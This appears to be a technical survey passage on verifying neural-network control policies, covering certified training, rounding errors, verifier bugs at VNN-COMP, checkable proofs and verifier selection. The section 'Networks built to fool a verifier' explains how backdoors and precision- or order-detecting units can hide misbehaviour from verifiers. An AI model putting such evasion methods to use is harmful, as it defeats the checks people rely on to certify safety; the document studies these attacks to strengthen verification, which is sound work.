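Another unicycle experiment, with two obstacles, compared a linear policy with a ReLU network of 64 hidden units. Sampled runs of the linear policy avoided both obstacles, but the boxes CROWN computed for it overlapped one. The network's boxes stayed clear of both for all 24 steps. A simpler policy is not always easier to certify, since it may pass closer to an obstacle or let trajectories from different starting states spread further apart.

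Training can also help with proofs that cover unlimited time. Chaudhury and colleagues added a training penalty on changes in the box from one step to the next. In one run, the box at step 23 lay inside the box at step 22, so a vehicle in the step-22 box can never leave it. CROWN alone was enough for this proof. But the box was about 5.5 units long and the goal only one unit wide, so the proof shows that the vehicle stays near the goal, not that it stays inside it.

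Exact derivatives also speed up training. On the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard nonlinear system with two state variables, training took 44.5 seconds, versus 187.6 seconds for an older method that estimates the gradients numerically. These times don't measure how quickly a verifier can check the trained policy.

### Training over longer horizons

Over many time steps, the sets of an untrained policy can grow so large that their size gives the optimiser little useful direction. In *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024) addressed this with a curriculum that first trains the policy to be provably safe over a short horizon, then extends the horizon in stages. To preserve safety at earlier steps as the horizon grew, they stored states that violated the safety limits or came close, and continued to train on them.

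The loss combines the ordinary reward, a penalty for unsafe states in simulated runs, and a penalty based on the bounds from α,β-CROWN. Each training step changes the weights only slightly, so the program can reuse information from earlier verification runs.

Wu and colleagues also allow more than one policy. If a policy is provably safe from only some starting states, the program keeps it for those states and trains another for the rest. This makes learning easier, but the certified system then consists of several networks and a rule for choosing among them.

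Wu and colleagues' motivating example is a drone that needs a safety guarantee for all 50 steps it takes to get past a series of obstacles. They tested their method on lane following, obstacle avoidance by a vehicle, and three drone tasks, and compared it with five existing methods for safe control. They report verified horizons up to ten times as long as those of the other methods, without a significant loss of reward. Their policies also stayed safe in simulation far beyond the verified horizon, which no policy from the other methods did, so they were safer as well as easier to verify. All the guarantees apply to environments modeled as ReLU networks, and a real drone may behave differently from its model.

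In 2026, Shen and Chou used their graphics-processor tool DiffReach for the same purpose. DiffReach can differentiate its reachable sets, so they added a penalty on the size of the sets to the usual training loss. The penalty is log(1 + W), where W is the sum of the widths of all the boxes in all directions. Summing widths avoids a weakness of volume, which can be small even when a box is long. A box measuring 10 by 0.01 by 0.01 has a volume of 0.001, less than the 0.008 of a cube with sides of 0.2, yet it may reach much further towards an obstacle.

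Shen and Chou's curriculum lengthens the horizon from one step to the full length while reducing the uncertainty in the starting state from a large value to the intended one. They tested it on a quadrotor and on a robot that pushes a T-shaped block, using 1,000 random starting sets. Networks trained this way had much tighter sets than ordinary networks and performed only slightly worse at prediction or tracking. They show both results in plots but give no single figure for the loss in performance.

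Shen and Chou also trained models of the environment in this way. This needs more caution because, while training a policy for small reachable sets can make the system itself more predictable, a model trained for them can simply underestimate how strongly the real system reacts. The proof then holds only for the model. Shen and Chou found that the computed sets were close to states sampled from the true dynamics. Sampling cannot rule out larger deviations elsewhere, however, and they suggest adding a measured bound on the model's error to the sets.

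### Policies made of linear pieces

A network's architecture can also make verification easier. Tian and colleagues, whose work appeared in 2023, divide the state space into a grid of boxes. Their network receives only the limits of the box that contains the current state, not the state itself, and outputs coefficients b, c₁, c₂ and so on. The action is then

u = b + c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + …

Every state in a box gets the same coefficients, so the policy is exactly linear within each box. After training, a program extracts one formula per box and passes them to Flow*, the tool for differential equations from the earlier comparison. The verifier does not have to approximate the network, but it still has to approximate the environment.

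The table shows some of the verification times in seconds. LinCon is their tool, and B1 and B5 are small benchmark systems with two and three state variables. POLAR and Verisig 2.0 verified ordinary networks trained for the same tasks.

| Task | Ordinary network | LinCon | POLAR | Verisig 2.0, one core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | ReLU, 2 layers of 20 | 2.11 | 3 | not applicable |
| B1 | tanh, 3 layers of 100 | 2.28 | 125 | 413 |
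| B5 | ReLU, 4 layers of 200 | 3.29 | 49 | not applicable |
| B5 | tanh, 4 layers of 200 | 3.29 | 157 | 1,443 |
| Cartpole | tanh, 3 layers of 64 | 151 | unfinished | unfinished |
| Quadrotor, 12 states | tanh, 3 layers of 64 | 1,054 | unfinished | unfinished |

The headline 438-fold speedup comes from the fourth row, where Verisig 2.0 used a single core. With 20 cores it took 191 seconds, which reduces the speedup to 58-fold. Against POLAR, the largest speedup is 55-fold, on B1 with the tanh network (Tian and colleagues give 47.7 in their text, but their table has the higher value). On the small ReLU network, the speedup is only 1.4-fold.

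These factors compare different policies, not different verifiers on the same policy. On B1 and the quadrotor, the new architecture reached the required reward with a single box, so the trained policy is one linear formula for each control input. Such a policy would be easier for any tool to verify than a network with hundreds of units. The quadrotor's reward depended only on keeping its altitude near a fixed value, and a linear formula was apparently enough for that. Verification is also possible for ordinary networks on systems of this size, as the POLAR-Express proof for a 12-state quadrotor showed.

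Cartpole is a better test of the architecture, because it needed 16 boxes. But the starting set was extremely narrow, since only the pole's angle varied, and only by a thousandth of a radian. Harder tasks may also need finer grids, and the number of boxes grows quickly with the number of state variables.

It is hard to say how much, if at all, this training method reduces reward. Tian and colleagues call the rewards comparable and show similar learning curves, each averaged over five trials. But they required every policy to reach the same reward threshold before verification, so we cannot tell from the tests whether ordinary networks would eventually have reached a higher reward. Training took between 6 and 30 per cent longer on the four tasks for which they list times. Because the action can jump at the edge of a box, they also tested the policies with random noise added to the observed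 state. The reward fell at a similar rate for both kinds of policy.

### Networks with binary weights

An older experiment measures the loss of reward more clearly. In *Deep Binary Reinforcement Learning for Scalable Verification*, Lazarus and Kochenderfer (2022) trained networks for Atari video games in which most weights and unit outputs take only two values. Mixed-integer programming can describe such networks exactly and can handle larger ones than it could with ordinary weights. They aimed to make an exact verifier fast enough, rather than replace it with an approximate one.

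The study compared an ordinary network with two binary networks, one of the same design and one with two extra layers. For each of 50 images from the game Q*bert, the verifier had up to 30 minutes to prove that a small change in brightness would not change the chosen action.

| | Ordinary | Binary, same design | Binary, two extra layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, Q*bert | 2,017 | 498 | 2,033 |
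| Average score, Breakout | 163 | 67 | 156 |
| Average score, Pong | 19 | −4 | 18 |
| Properties proved, Q*bert | 0 of 50 | 39 of 50 | 26 of 50 |

The binary network that was easiest to verify lost three quarters of the Q*bert score. Adding layers restored the score but reduced the number of proofs by a third, to 26, which still looks much better than none.

The comparison has two weaknesses. Lazarus and Kochenderfer used Marabou for the ordinary network and their own mixed-integer program for the binary ones, so the difference may partly come from the verifiers. The allowed change was also tiny, because the changes across all 28,224 input pixels could total at most 1 per cent of one pixel's brightness range. That makes the failure on the ordinary network more striking, but it also makes the 26 proofs weak evidence of robustness to realistic changes in the image.

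### The paradox of certified training

In image classification, researchers have repeatedly found that training with tighter bounds gives worse results, although it might be expected to give better ones. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) call this the paradox of certified training in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*. They trained the same classifier of handwritten digits with different kinds of bounds, then measured the share of test images on which they could prove the answer robust. The tightness score comes from a separate test on one normally trained network, and higher means tighter.

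| Bounds used in training | Tightness | Proved robust |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| Intervals at unstable units only | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN with ranges from intervals | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| Parallel lines around each bend | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

Jovanović and colleagues prove that with a perfect optimiser, a training method whose bounds are always tighter could never do worse. But actual training relies on gradients, and tighter bounds can make the loss surface much harder to optimise that way.

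Part of the difficulty is that some bounds, unlike those from interval arithmetic, jump as the weights change. Take a network with a single unit, y = ReLU(x + w) + 1, where x lies between −1 and 1 and w is the weight to train. CROWN without optimised slopes uses whichever of two lower lines leaves the smaller area between the upper and lower lines. For w between −1 and 0 it uses the flat line, which gives a lower bound of 1 on y, and for w between 0 and 1 it uses the sloping line, which gives w. Suppose we train w to reduce this bound, starting from w = 0.5. The bound falls steadily towards 0 as w falls, but jumps to 1 once w passes zero. The gradient there is zero, so training gets stuck with a bound of 1, which is worse than the 0.5 it started with.

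The other difficulty is sensitivity, meaning how the bounds respond to changes in the network's weights. When training changes the first layer's weights, interval bounds change piecewise linearly. CROWN's upper lines have slopes of the form u/(u − l), and these fractions multiply from layer to layer. For a network with two hidden layers of 64 units, the formula of Jovanović and colleagues allows the bounds to be ratios of polynomials of degree up to 24,576. That degree is a worst case, but such functions can have many poor local optima. The continuous method with parallel lines also did badly, which suggests that removing the jumps is not enough.

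Later work showed that better optimisation can reverse the advantage of intervals over tighter bounds. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (Balauca, Müller and colleagues, 2024) averages the loss over small random changes to the weights, which smooths out jumps and shallow dips. Ordinary training gave 91.23 per cent certified accuracy with intervals and 90.04 per cent with DeepPoly, which is mathematically the same as CROWN. With smoothing, DeepPoly reached 91.88 per cent. Too little smoothing leaves the dips in place and too much flattens the loss surface, so the amount has to suit the network.

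Both studies tested image classifiers, so they do not show whether the paradox holds for control policies. The simple loop, where the next state is x + u, gives a reason to doubt that interval training would work as well for them. Suppose the policy is u = −kx, where k is trained and x lies within ±r. If the verifier computes the range of u separately, it bounds the next state by (1 + k)r for k ≥ 0. This bound is smallest at k = 0, so a penalty on the size of the set would train the policy to do nothing. If the verifier keeps the link between x and u, the bound is |1 − k|r, which is smallest at k = 1, where the policy brings the state to zero in one step. Classifiers have no feedback loop, so training them cannot cause this problem.

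The control experiments are consistent with this argument but don't test it directly. Both Chaudhury et al. and Shen and Chou trained successfully with CROWN-style bounds, but their main comparisons did not include the same training with interval bounds. However, the interval tool in Shen and Chou's comparison often produced infinite sets, which provide no usable gradient for training.

### Lost reward, fitting to one verifier, and a second check

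There is little evidence on how much reward is lost by training a policy to be easier to verify. Only the Atari experiment gives full scores alongside numbers of proofs, and the drop there ranged from almost nothing to three quarters of the score, depending on the size of the network. The control studies mostly show similar curves on tasks with short horizons and simple goals. A user with a harder task would also have to train an ordinary policy to measure the difference in reward.

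Training with a verifier's bounds also fits the policy to those bounds. Jovanović and colleagues found that certification usually works best with the same kind of bounds used in training. A tool that approximates the network differently may therefore compute much looser bounds for a policy trained with CROWN, and return "unknown" even though the policy is safe. This could happen when the user later changes software. The original proof is still correct, because valid bounds hold for any weights, however training found them.

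When a policy is trained to pass a verifier, a mistake in the verification code is more dangerous, because training searches for weights that satisfy the code, including its errors. This probably happened with the stability method DITL, whose training no longer succeeded on one system after Yang and colleagues corrected a mistake in its code. Some training methods use invalid bounds on purpose. Balauca and colleagues note that leading methods for image classifiers make their interval bounds artificially narrow, because sound intervals restrict the network too much. A low training loss under such bounds does not prove that the network meets its specification.

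Even with valid bounds, a penalty discourages unsafe sets but does not forbid them. The final check therefore has to use sound bounds on the finished weights, preferably in a tool that shares no code with the training program. This check can be much slower than the bounds used in training. The unicycle training above ran for 20,000 rounds of 24 time steps, or 480,000 set computations. At one second each, these would take five and a half days, whereas an hour for a single final proof is usually acceptable.

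## Can an exact verifier's answer be trusted?

A "safe" answer from an exact verifier can still be wrong about the running system. The verifier's arithmetic may not match the deployed network's, its code may contain bugs, and the environment model it analysed may differ from the real environment. For an honestly trained control policy, rounding errors are usually tiny, while errors in the environment model can be as large as the safety margin. Bugs are a practical concern too, since five of the seven tools at VNN-COMP 2025 gave answers that the organisers counted as wrong under at least one of two scoring rules.

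### How rounding can break a proof

Most verifiers analyse a network as a function of real numbers, but a computer runs it with floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, and rounds the result of each operation. The common 32-bit format can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴ (16,777,216), but only the even ones just above that.

Suppose that at some state the margin R − L of the Cartpole policy is the sum 1 + 1 + 2²⁴ − 2²⁴. The true value is 2, so the policy should push right. A computer using 32-bit floating point also gets 2 if it adds from left to right. But if it starts with 2²⁴ and adds the first 1, it rounds 16,777,217 back to 16,777,216. It loses the second 1 in the same way, so the margin after the subtraction is 0. The Cartpole property counts ties as unsafe, so the deployed policy violates it even though the proof over the real numbers is correct.

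Careful verifiers round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, which is called outward rounding. The resulting interval always contains the true value, but it may not contain the value that the deployed network computes. If the verifier adds the sum above from left to right, it does no rounding, so its interval contains only 2, while the deployed network may output 0.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove in *No Soundness in the Real World* that if a computer may add numbers in any order, then under every standard rounding rule an outward-rounded interval misses a possible result for some sums. The interval is reliable if the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding rule as the deployed network. However, the order can depend on the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs the network processes at once.

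### What it costs to allow for rounding

DeepPoly and DeepZ, two tools based on bound propagation, are claimed to be sound under floating-point arithmetic, and Kaulen and colleagues repeat a similar claim by PyRAT's developers. Szász and colleagues write that implementations of CROWN also evaluate their final formulas with interval arithmetic.

Outward rounding loosens bounds very little. In 32-bit arithmetic, one operation moves a bound by at most about one part in eight million, which is negligible next to a relaxation gap of 0.1. The slowdown depends on the implementation. Bound propagation computes lower and upper bounds anyway, but standard matrix routines round to the nearest number. A tool that relies on them must either replace them with slower routines or widen its bounds afterwards.

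Covering every possible order of addition costs more tightness. A standard result in numerical analysis says that, for n terms in 32-bit arithmetic, the computed sum differs from the true one by at most

(n − 1) × 2⁻²⁴ × (sum of the terms' absolute values).

For the four terms above, the formula gives about 6, so the verifier would get a range from −4 to 8 and return "unknown". For 64 terms no larger than 1, it gives at most 0.00024. The formula covers only additions, so a full analysis would also have to include rounding errors in the products and carry all the errors through the later layers.

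Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the order of operations with the largest rounding error is NP-hard, but a verifier needs only a bound on the error that holds for every order. A developer who has such a bound for the whole policy can ask for a proof that the safety margin exceeds the bound, rather than just zero. Even a loose proof can then be useful, because a proven margin of 0.1 leaves room for rounding, while an exact verifier that reports only "safe" doesn't show whether the margin is 0.1 or 10⁻⁹.

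### Networks built to fool a verifier

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that rounding can also produce false proofs for untampered networks. They efficiently searched for inputs on which a pretrained network violated the robustness that a complete verifier had reported. They also constructed architectures and weights that caused an incomplete verifier to return wrong results. According to Szász and colleagues, the attack works only if the verifier and the deployed network use different precision.

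Zombori and colleagues published a different attack in 2021, which exploits numerical errors in the verifier's optimisation solver. They placed a backdoor (a part of the network that changes its behaviour when triggered) where the solver's errors would conceal it. When Szász and colleagues repeated the attack, it worked against MIPVerify, MN-BaB and RefinePoly, all of which use optimisation in some form. It did not work against DeepPoly, DeepZ or the 64-bit versions of two CROWN-based verifiers.

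Szász and colleagues' own attack exploits the deployed network's arithmetic, so a better solver doesn't prevent it. They added detector units to a classifier of handwritten digits. Each unit adds large and small constants, much like the sum above, and the result reveals the precision or the order of the calculation. In the targeted environment, the detector makes the network misclassify the digits, and accuracy falls from 98.11 to 0.11 per cent. With one of the detectors, a network running on a graphics processor misclassified nearly every image when given one at a time but worked normally on batches of ten.

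The table shows how often the order detectors triggered in eight combinations of library, hardware and batch size, and how many of ten verifier configurations missed the backdoor.

| Detector | Environments that triggered it | Verifier configurations misled |
|---|---|---|
| Order of addition, easy to detect | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Order of addition, harder | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Order of addition, hardest | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |
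| Precision | any with the targeted precision | 10 of 10 |

The hardest order detector never triggered, so its threat is theoretical in these environments. The precision detector is more worrying because a developer might well verify a policy in 64-bit arithmetic and deploy it in 32-bit. Using the same precision for both removes that weakness.

A backdoor requires someone who wants to mislead the verifier, so these results matter most when a policy comes from an untrusted supplier. They do not show how often rounding changes the actions of an ordinary policy.

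### Wrong answers at VNN-COMP

Kaulen and colleagues scored the 2025 competition twice because some counterexamples violated the property on one machine but not on another. In the main ranking, a counterexample counted only if the network still violated the property when the organisers ran the network on it. The alternative ranking allowed a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. The table covers the 16 benchmarks of the regular track. Its error counts include missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false "safe" answers.

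| Tool | Answers given | Counted as wrong, no tolerance | Counted as wrong, tolerance of 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,575 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,442 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 2,092 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 1,874 | 2 | 20 |
| nnenum | 1,596 | 0 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 1,494 | 55 | 437 |
| NNV | 1,101 | 0 | 19 |

SobolBox's errors are unsurprising, since its "safe" answers are based on sampling. For the other tools, the error rate is below 2 per cent even with the tolerance, which is still high for a certificate that is supposed to be a proof, though low for a competition.

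All of NNV's errors came from one image-classification benchmark with 200 queries. NNV answered "safe" to 190 of them and never "unsafe", and it ranked first on the benchmark in the main ranking. With the tolerance, 19 of the 190 answers counted as wrong, and its score on the benchmark fell to zero. NNV's team had recently added a method for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the errors.

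Neither column counts false proofs exactly. Because of the tolerance, a correct "safe" answer counts as wrong if the property holds by less than 10⁻⁶, and PyRAT's two errors may be of this kind. False proofs can also go uncounted, because the organisers usually notice a false "safe" only when another tool finds a counterexample. The zeros for α,β-CROWN and nnenum are therefore good evidence that these tools are reliable, but they do not prove that the code is correct.

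Errors were rare on the two control benchmarks in the regular track where they occurred. SobolBox gave the only wrong answer on ACAS Xu, and CORA answered one of the 12 neural certificate queries incorrectly.

A false "safe" can also come from a component that the verifier's developers did not write. In a footnote to their report on the 2024 competition, Brix and colleagues describe an error in Marabou on transformer-based image classifiers. Marabou passed these problems to Gurobi, a commercial optimisation solver, which sometimes reported that no solution existed where a counterexample was expected. The α,β-CROWN team discovered the error, and Marabou's developers were still investigating it at the time of the report.

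A second verifier catches such errors only if it does not share the faulty component. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT can both use Gurobi, and NNV relies on CORA for nonlinear environments. Agreement within either pair is weaker evidence than agreement between tools with separate solvers.

### Benchmarks with known answers

An ordinary benchmark cannot expose a false "safe" answer if no tool finds the counterexample. SoundnessBench contains planted counterexamples that standard gradient searches are unlikely to find. All 50 properties in the 2025 set are violated, so any "safe" answer probably indicates a bug in the verifier, according to Kaulen and colleagues.

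α,β-CROWN found a counterexample for all 50. NeuralSAT found 30 and returned "safe" for 12, and CORA found none and returned "safe" for 18. Remarkably, the main ranking gave points for these 30 "safe" answers, although it also gave α,β-CROWN points for the opposite answers. Only the ranking with the tolerance penalised them.

The α,β-CROWN team proposed this benchmark, so it may have known better than its rivals what to look for. The network also has about 12,000 inputs and 1.7 million parameters, far more than a typical control policy. Even so, 30 false proofs on 50 queries show that a verifier with a good record on ordinary benchmarks can still have serious errors.

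Another benchmark, SAT ReLU, includes safe properties as well as violated ones. It turns 100 logic puzzles into ReLU networks with one hidden layer, in much the same way as Soltanalian's construction. Half of the puzzles have a solution, and the correct answers are all known in advance. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA answered all 100 correctly. PyRAT, nnenum and NNV left many unanswered but made no errors, while SobolBox gave 33 wrong answers.

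NeuralSAT and CORA thus had perfect results on one test of correctness but produced false proofs on the other. A test suite for a control policy should use networks of the same size and architecture as the policy, with violations planted in them.

### Simulated runs outside the computed set

Closed-loop tools also have to solve the environment's equations, so they have more code that can fail. In their comparison of seven tools, Wang and colleagues found that CORA's computed sets for QUAD20, the 12-state quadrotor, did not contain the simulated runs, which makes any proof based on those sets invalid. Wang and colleagues recorded the result as "unknown" and noted the problem.

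On the small benchmark where both CORA's sets and its simulations deviated, a likely cause is that CORA was given a different version of the system, perhaps through an error in translating the model. Wang and colleagues do not say whether either problem came from CORA's code or from how they set it up. Their finding applies to the version of CORA they ran for the 2023 comparison and does not show that the current version computes wrong sets.

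Simulation can catch errors of this size with little compute. If even one simulated run leaves the computed set, the set, the simulation or the translation of the model is wrong. A thousand runs that stay inside are weaker evidence, since random runs rarely reach the extreme states where a slightly undersized set would fail.

RINO crashed on several tasks because of divisions by zero. These crashes are less dangerous than a reachable set that is too small, because a tool that stops without an answer cannot certify an unsafe policy.

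### Proofs that a separate program can check

A verifier can also produce a proof of its "safe" answer that a much simpler program can check. Isac, Katz (one of Marabou's developers) and colleagues described such a method in 2022, and two more followed in 2025. Kaulen and colleagues name mandatory proofs of "safe" results as a longer-term goal for VNN-COMP.

The two-unit network from earlier shows what the checker does. The property is that y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) never exceeds 2.5. Branch and bound left three cases, and the proof has to show that each one rules out a violation. In the case h₁ ≤ 0, the first unit is off, so y = z₂. The verifier supplies three inequalities and a multiplier for each:

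- 1 × (z₂ − x₁/2 + x₂/2 ≤ 1), the upper line for the second unit
- ½ × (x₁ ≤ 1), from the input box
- ½ × (−x₂ ≤ 1), from the input box

Adding them cancels x₁ and x₂ and leaves z₂ ≤ 2, which contradicts y > 2.5. The checker only has to confirm that the multipliers are not negative, the inequalities are valid, and the sum is correct, regardless of how the verifier found the multipliers. The other two cases need only the input limits. If both units are on, y = 2x₁, so doubling x₁ ≤ 1 gives y ≤ 2. If only the first is on, adding x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≤ 1 gives the same limit.

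The checker must also confirm that the three cases cover the whole box. It must confirm the range of every hidden unit too, because the upper line used above is valid only if h₂ lies between −2 and 2. In deeper networks, proving these ranges can take up a large part of the full proof.

A checker can calculate with exact fractions, which avoids rounding but takes longer than floating-point arithmetic. Checking still usually takes less computation than verification, because adding inequalities with given multipliers is much easier than solving a linear program to find the multipliers.

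Storage can be a bigger problem than time. In the Cartpole network, each of the 128 hidden units has three lines and the input has eight limits, so each case has 392 possible multipliers. At eight bytes each, they take about 3 kilobytes, so a proof with a million cases could take 3 gigabytes. For the quadrotor with lidar, α,β-CROWN processed 2.7 billion boxes, which would take 270 gigabytes at only 100 bytes per box. These are rough estimates without compression, and many multipliers would be zero. They suggest that proof checking suits small policies with few splits better than the largest stability proofs.

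A checked proof protects against bugs in the verifier's search and rounding errors in its solver, but not against an error in the checker, a misread network file or different rounding in the deployed network. It also doesn't show that the model of the environment is right.

### An exact proof for the wrong model

In the simple loop from earlier (x′ = x + u, with u = −0.5x), if x starts between −1 and 1, an exact verifier finds that x lies within ±0.001 after ten steps. Suppose the real system has a disturbance, such as wind, that can add or subtract up to 0.1 at every step. The true range after ten steps is then ±0.2. If the safety limit at that point is 0.15, the exact verifier returns "safe" for a system that can exceed the limit.

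A looser verifier might allow for the disturbance but add an approximation error of another 0.1 per step. It would then compute a range of ±0.4 after ten steps, twice as wide as necessary. With a limit of 0.15 it returns "unknown", which is less precise than the exact answer but not misleading. With a limit of 0.5 it proves the real system safe. If it allows for too little wind, however, its proof is as invalid as an exact proof that ignores wind.

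Errors in the modeled dynamics can matter even without wind. In the model, a vehicle starts at distance 1 from a wall and each step halves the distance, so an exact proof shows that the vehicle never reaches the wall. But if the vehicle starts from rest and the policy receives each measurement one step late, the distances are 1, 0.5, 0 and −0.25, so the vehicle reaches the wall in the second step.

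Wang and colleagues model the environment without noise or disturbances, so their proofs hold only for systems that follow the equations exactly. Their docking model also fixes the spacecraft's mass at 12, although a real spacecraft gets lighter as it burns fuel.

Exact methods can make this problem worse because they often require a simplified environment, as mixed-integer programming does for the pendulum. In LSNC-ReLU, the quadrotor benchmark at VNN-COMP 2025, a small ReLU network replaces the physical equations so that verifiers only have to handle ReLU units. α,β-CROWN answered all 80 queries, but its proofs are about this network. The verdicts don't show the error introduced by replacing the equations, whereas a verifier that approximated the equations itself would include that error in its bounds. The proofs would apply to the original equations only if someone also bounded the network's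 error and included it in the check.

The input set can also be wrong. The Cartpole property gives the pole's angle in radians. If the control software passes the angle to the policy in degrees, the network receives values far outside the verified box. The docking policy is vulnerable to a similar mistake because it expects positions divided by 1,000 and velocities multiplied by two.

A set of starting states can also be too narrow to be useful. The docking proof allows each position coordinate to start anywhere between 24 and 26, but both velocity components must start at exactly −0.1378. Taken literally, the proof does not cover a spacecraft that starts at −0.1379. Allowing a small range of velocities would probably make the verification slower and its bounds looser, but a real spacecraft could then start inside the verified set.

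## How should a verifier be chosen for safety-critical use?

A sensible default is to run a fast sound verifier on every case and use exact methods only for the cases it leaves undecided. Any case still undecided when the time runs out counts as uncertified and needs a fallback, such as a simpler controller that takes over. How much time to allow depends on how soon the user needs the answer and how much harm a missed hazard would cause. Aviation authorities, who will have to judge such evidence, have not yet finished rules for policies trained by reinforcement learning.

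### Five recommendations and the data behind them

In their 2026 survey, Marzari and colleagues recommend a type of verifier for each of five purposes. Their own measurements only partly cover these purposes, and all concern single decisions by fully connected ReLU policies that choose from a fixed list of actions.

For local robustness, which asks whether sensor noise around a state can lead to an unsafe action, they suggest methods that over-approximate the set of outputs. Their plot of running times covers queries of this kind. But the two tools that scaled best also split undecided cases, so the data support fast bounds followed by splitting and provide little evidence about over-approximation on its own.

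The survey recommends satisfiability solvers for debugging because they return a concrete state in which the policy fails. It doesn't report separate times for finding counterexamples, so its data don't test this advice. Other complete verifiers also return counterexamples, and α,β-CROWN looks for one by gradient search before it computes any bounds. A developer who wants to find bugs quickly should probably start with such a search and use a solver if it finds nothing.

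The survey's third recommendation favours linear relaxations and probabilistic methods for high-dimensional policies and for checks repeated over many states. The plot supports relaxations for large numbers of queries, but it can't support them for high dimensions because the policies have only four to eight inputs. The figures for probabilistic methods come from a different task, mapping preimages.

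Marzari and colleagues recommend enumeration tools such as PREMAP and RF-ProVe for locating and measuring unsafe regions. These tools suit the task almost by definition, since the others return a verdict instead of a region. The paper's table is more useful for choosing among the enumeration tools, although only one of its four tasks has an exact result to compare against.

For safety over long horizons, they prefer closed-loop methods or certificates such as barrier functions. They give no measurements to support this preference and call the lack of standard benchmarks an open challenge. The advice is still sound, because a verifier that is fast on single decisions can leave most closed-loop tasks unsettled, as α,β-CROWN did in the POLAR-Express comparison.

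The recommendations match tools to questions reasonably well. They don't cover how long to run a tool or what to do when it returns "unknown", and those two decisions determine most of the time and effort that verification takes.

### The claim, the tolerable error and the time budget

The choice of verifier depends first on the property to be proved. A single-decision check is the right kind for "the policy never pushes left in this box." Proving that "the pole stays within 12 degrees for 500 steps" also requires a model of the cart, so a verifier that analyzes only the policy cannot do it, however tight its bounds are.

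The user then has to decide which kind of error is tolerable. Certifying a policy for release requires a sound verifier, and a map that triggers alarms must over-approximate the unsafe region. A bug search can miss some bugs, but the ones it reports should be real. During training, both kinds of error are tolerable if a sound verifier checks the finished policy afterward.

The time budget rules out many of the remaining options.

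| Use | Time available | Suitable method | If the result is "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor in operation | milliseconds per decision | lookup in a stored map, or one pass of simple bounds | the backup controller acts |
| Training loop | seconds to minutes per round | bounds that the optimiser can differentiate | the loss penalises the loose bound |
| Check before release | hours to days | fast bounds, then branching or an exact solver | the region stays uncertified |

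For a monitor, the worst-case time matters more than the average. A policy that acts 50 times a second leaves 20 milliseconds per decision to run both the policy and the monitor. One pass of interval arithmetic takes the same short time on every state. Branch and bound may take a millisecond on one state and an hour on the next, so it can serve as a monitor only with a strict time limit. Even an easy policy query typically took α,β-CROWN 0.3 seconds in 2022, which is 15 times the 20 milliseconds available in this example.

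Before release, the same 0.3 seconds would hardly matter. The user can run slow methods overnight and recheck doubtful cases with a second tool. The budget should cover these rechecks and a full new run after every change to the policy's weights, since a proof applies only to the network the verifier analysed.

### Fast checks first, exact checks for the rest

Suppose a user has divided the operating range of a policy into 1,000 regions. A fast sound check takes 0.1 seconds per region and settles 90 per cent of them. An exact check takes 60 seconds per region. Running the fast check everywhere and the exact check on the remaining 100 regions takes

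1,000 × 0.1 + 100 × 60 = 6,100 seconds,

or about 1 hour and 42 minutes. Exact checks of all 1,000 regions would take 60,000 seconds, almost 17 hours. The two procedures give the same verdicts, because a sound "safe" from the fast check is as valid as one from the exact check.

In general, with N regions, a fast check of f seconds, an exact check of e seconds and an undecided share u, the total is

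T = N(f + ue).

The fast check takes only 100 seconds in total, so almost all the time goes to the undecided regions. The speed-up is therefore close to 1/u, and it shrinks quickly as looser bounds leave more regions undecided.

| Settled by the fast check | Exact checks needed | Total time (s) | Speed-up over exact checks alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10 | 700 | 86 |
| 90% | 100 | 6,100 | 9.8 |
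| 70% | 300 | 18,100 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 500 | 30,100 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 900 | 54,100 | 1.1 |
| 0% | 1,000 | 60,100 | 1.0 |

Trying the fast check first is almost never a mistake. It makes up for the time it takes if it settles two of the 1,000 regions, and if it settles none, the user loses less than two minutes. However, a check that settles half the regions saves far less time than one that settles 99 per cent, even if both take a tenth of a second per region.

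The formula also shows how much extra time a tighter method can take. Raising the settled share from 90 to 95 per cent avoids 50 exact checks, or 3,000 seconds. If the tighter method runs on all 1,000 regions, it saves time overall as long as it adds less than three seconds per region, which is 30 times as long as the original check takes. If it runs only on the 100 regions that the first check left open, it can take just under 30 seconds per region and still save time. This is why it helps to use several stages, each slower and tighter than the one before.

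One of these stages should search for counterexamples. Bounds cannot prove a region safe if it contains an unsafe state, so every such region goes to the exact solver unless a search finds the violation first. Suppose 40 of the 100 open regions contain an unsafe state, and a gradient search taking half a second per region finds violations in 30 of them. The exact solver then has 70 regions left to check, and the total time falls to 100 + 50 + 70 × 60 = 4,350 seconds.

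The example favours the fast check by assuming that the exact check takes 60 seconds on every region. Modern exact verifiers compute quick bounds first and stop early on easy cases. If the exact verifier needed one second for each of the 900 easy regions, running it on everything would take 6,900 seconds, and a separate fast check would save only 12 per cent of that time. Tools like α,β-CROWN already do much of the two-stage procedure internally. A separate first stage is more useful when the exact tool has no quick check of its own or has a large fixed overhead per query.

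### Reporting what stays undecided

Some exact checks will not finish. Suppose the user sets a limit of 300 seconds per region, 90 of the 100 open regions take an average of 60 seconds each, and the other 10 reach the limit. The whole run takes 100 + 5,400 + 3,000 = 8,500 seconds and leaves 10 regions undecided.

Those ten regions are uncertified, and the certificate should list them. The verifier settled 99 per cent of the regions, but that figure is a poor guide to risk, because a policy that balances a pole may spend half its time in the other 1 per cent. A useful report also includes how often simulated runs enter the unsettled regions, along with the verifier, its version, the number format and the time limit, so that others can repeat the verification. Regions with a counterexample should be listed separately, because more computing time will not change their verdict.

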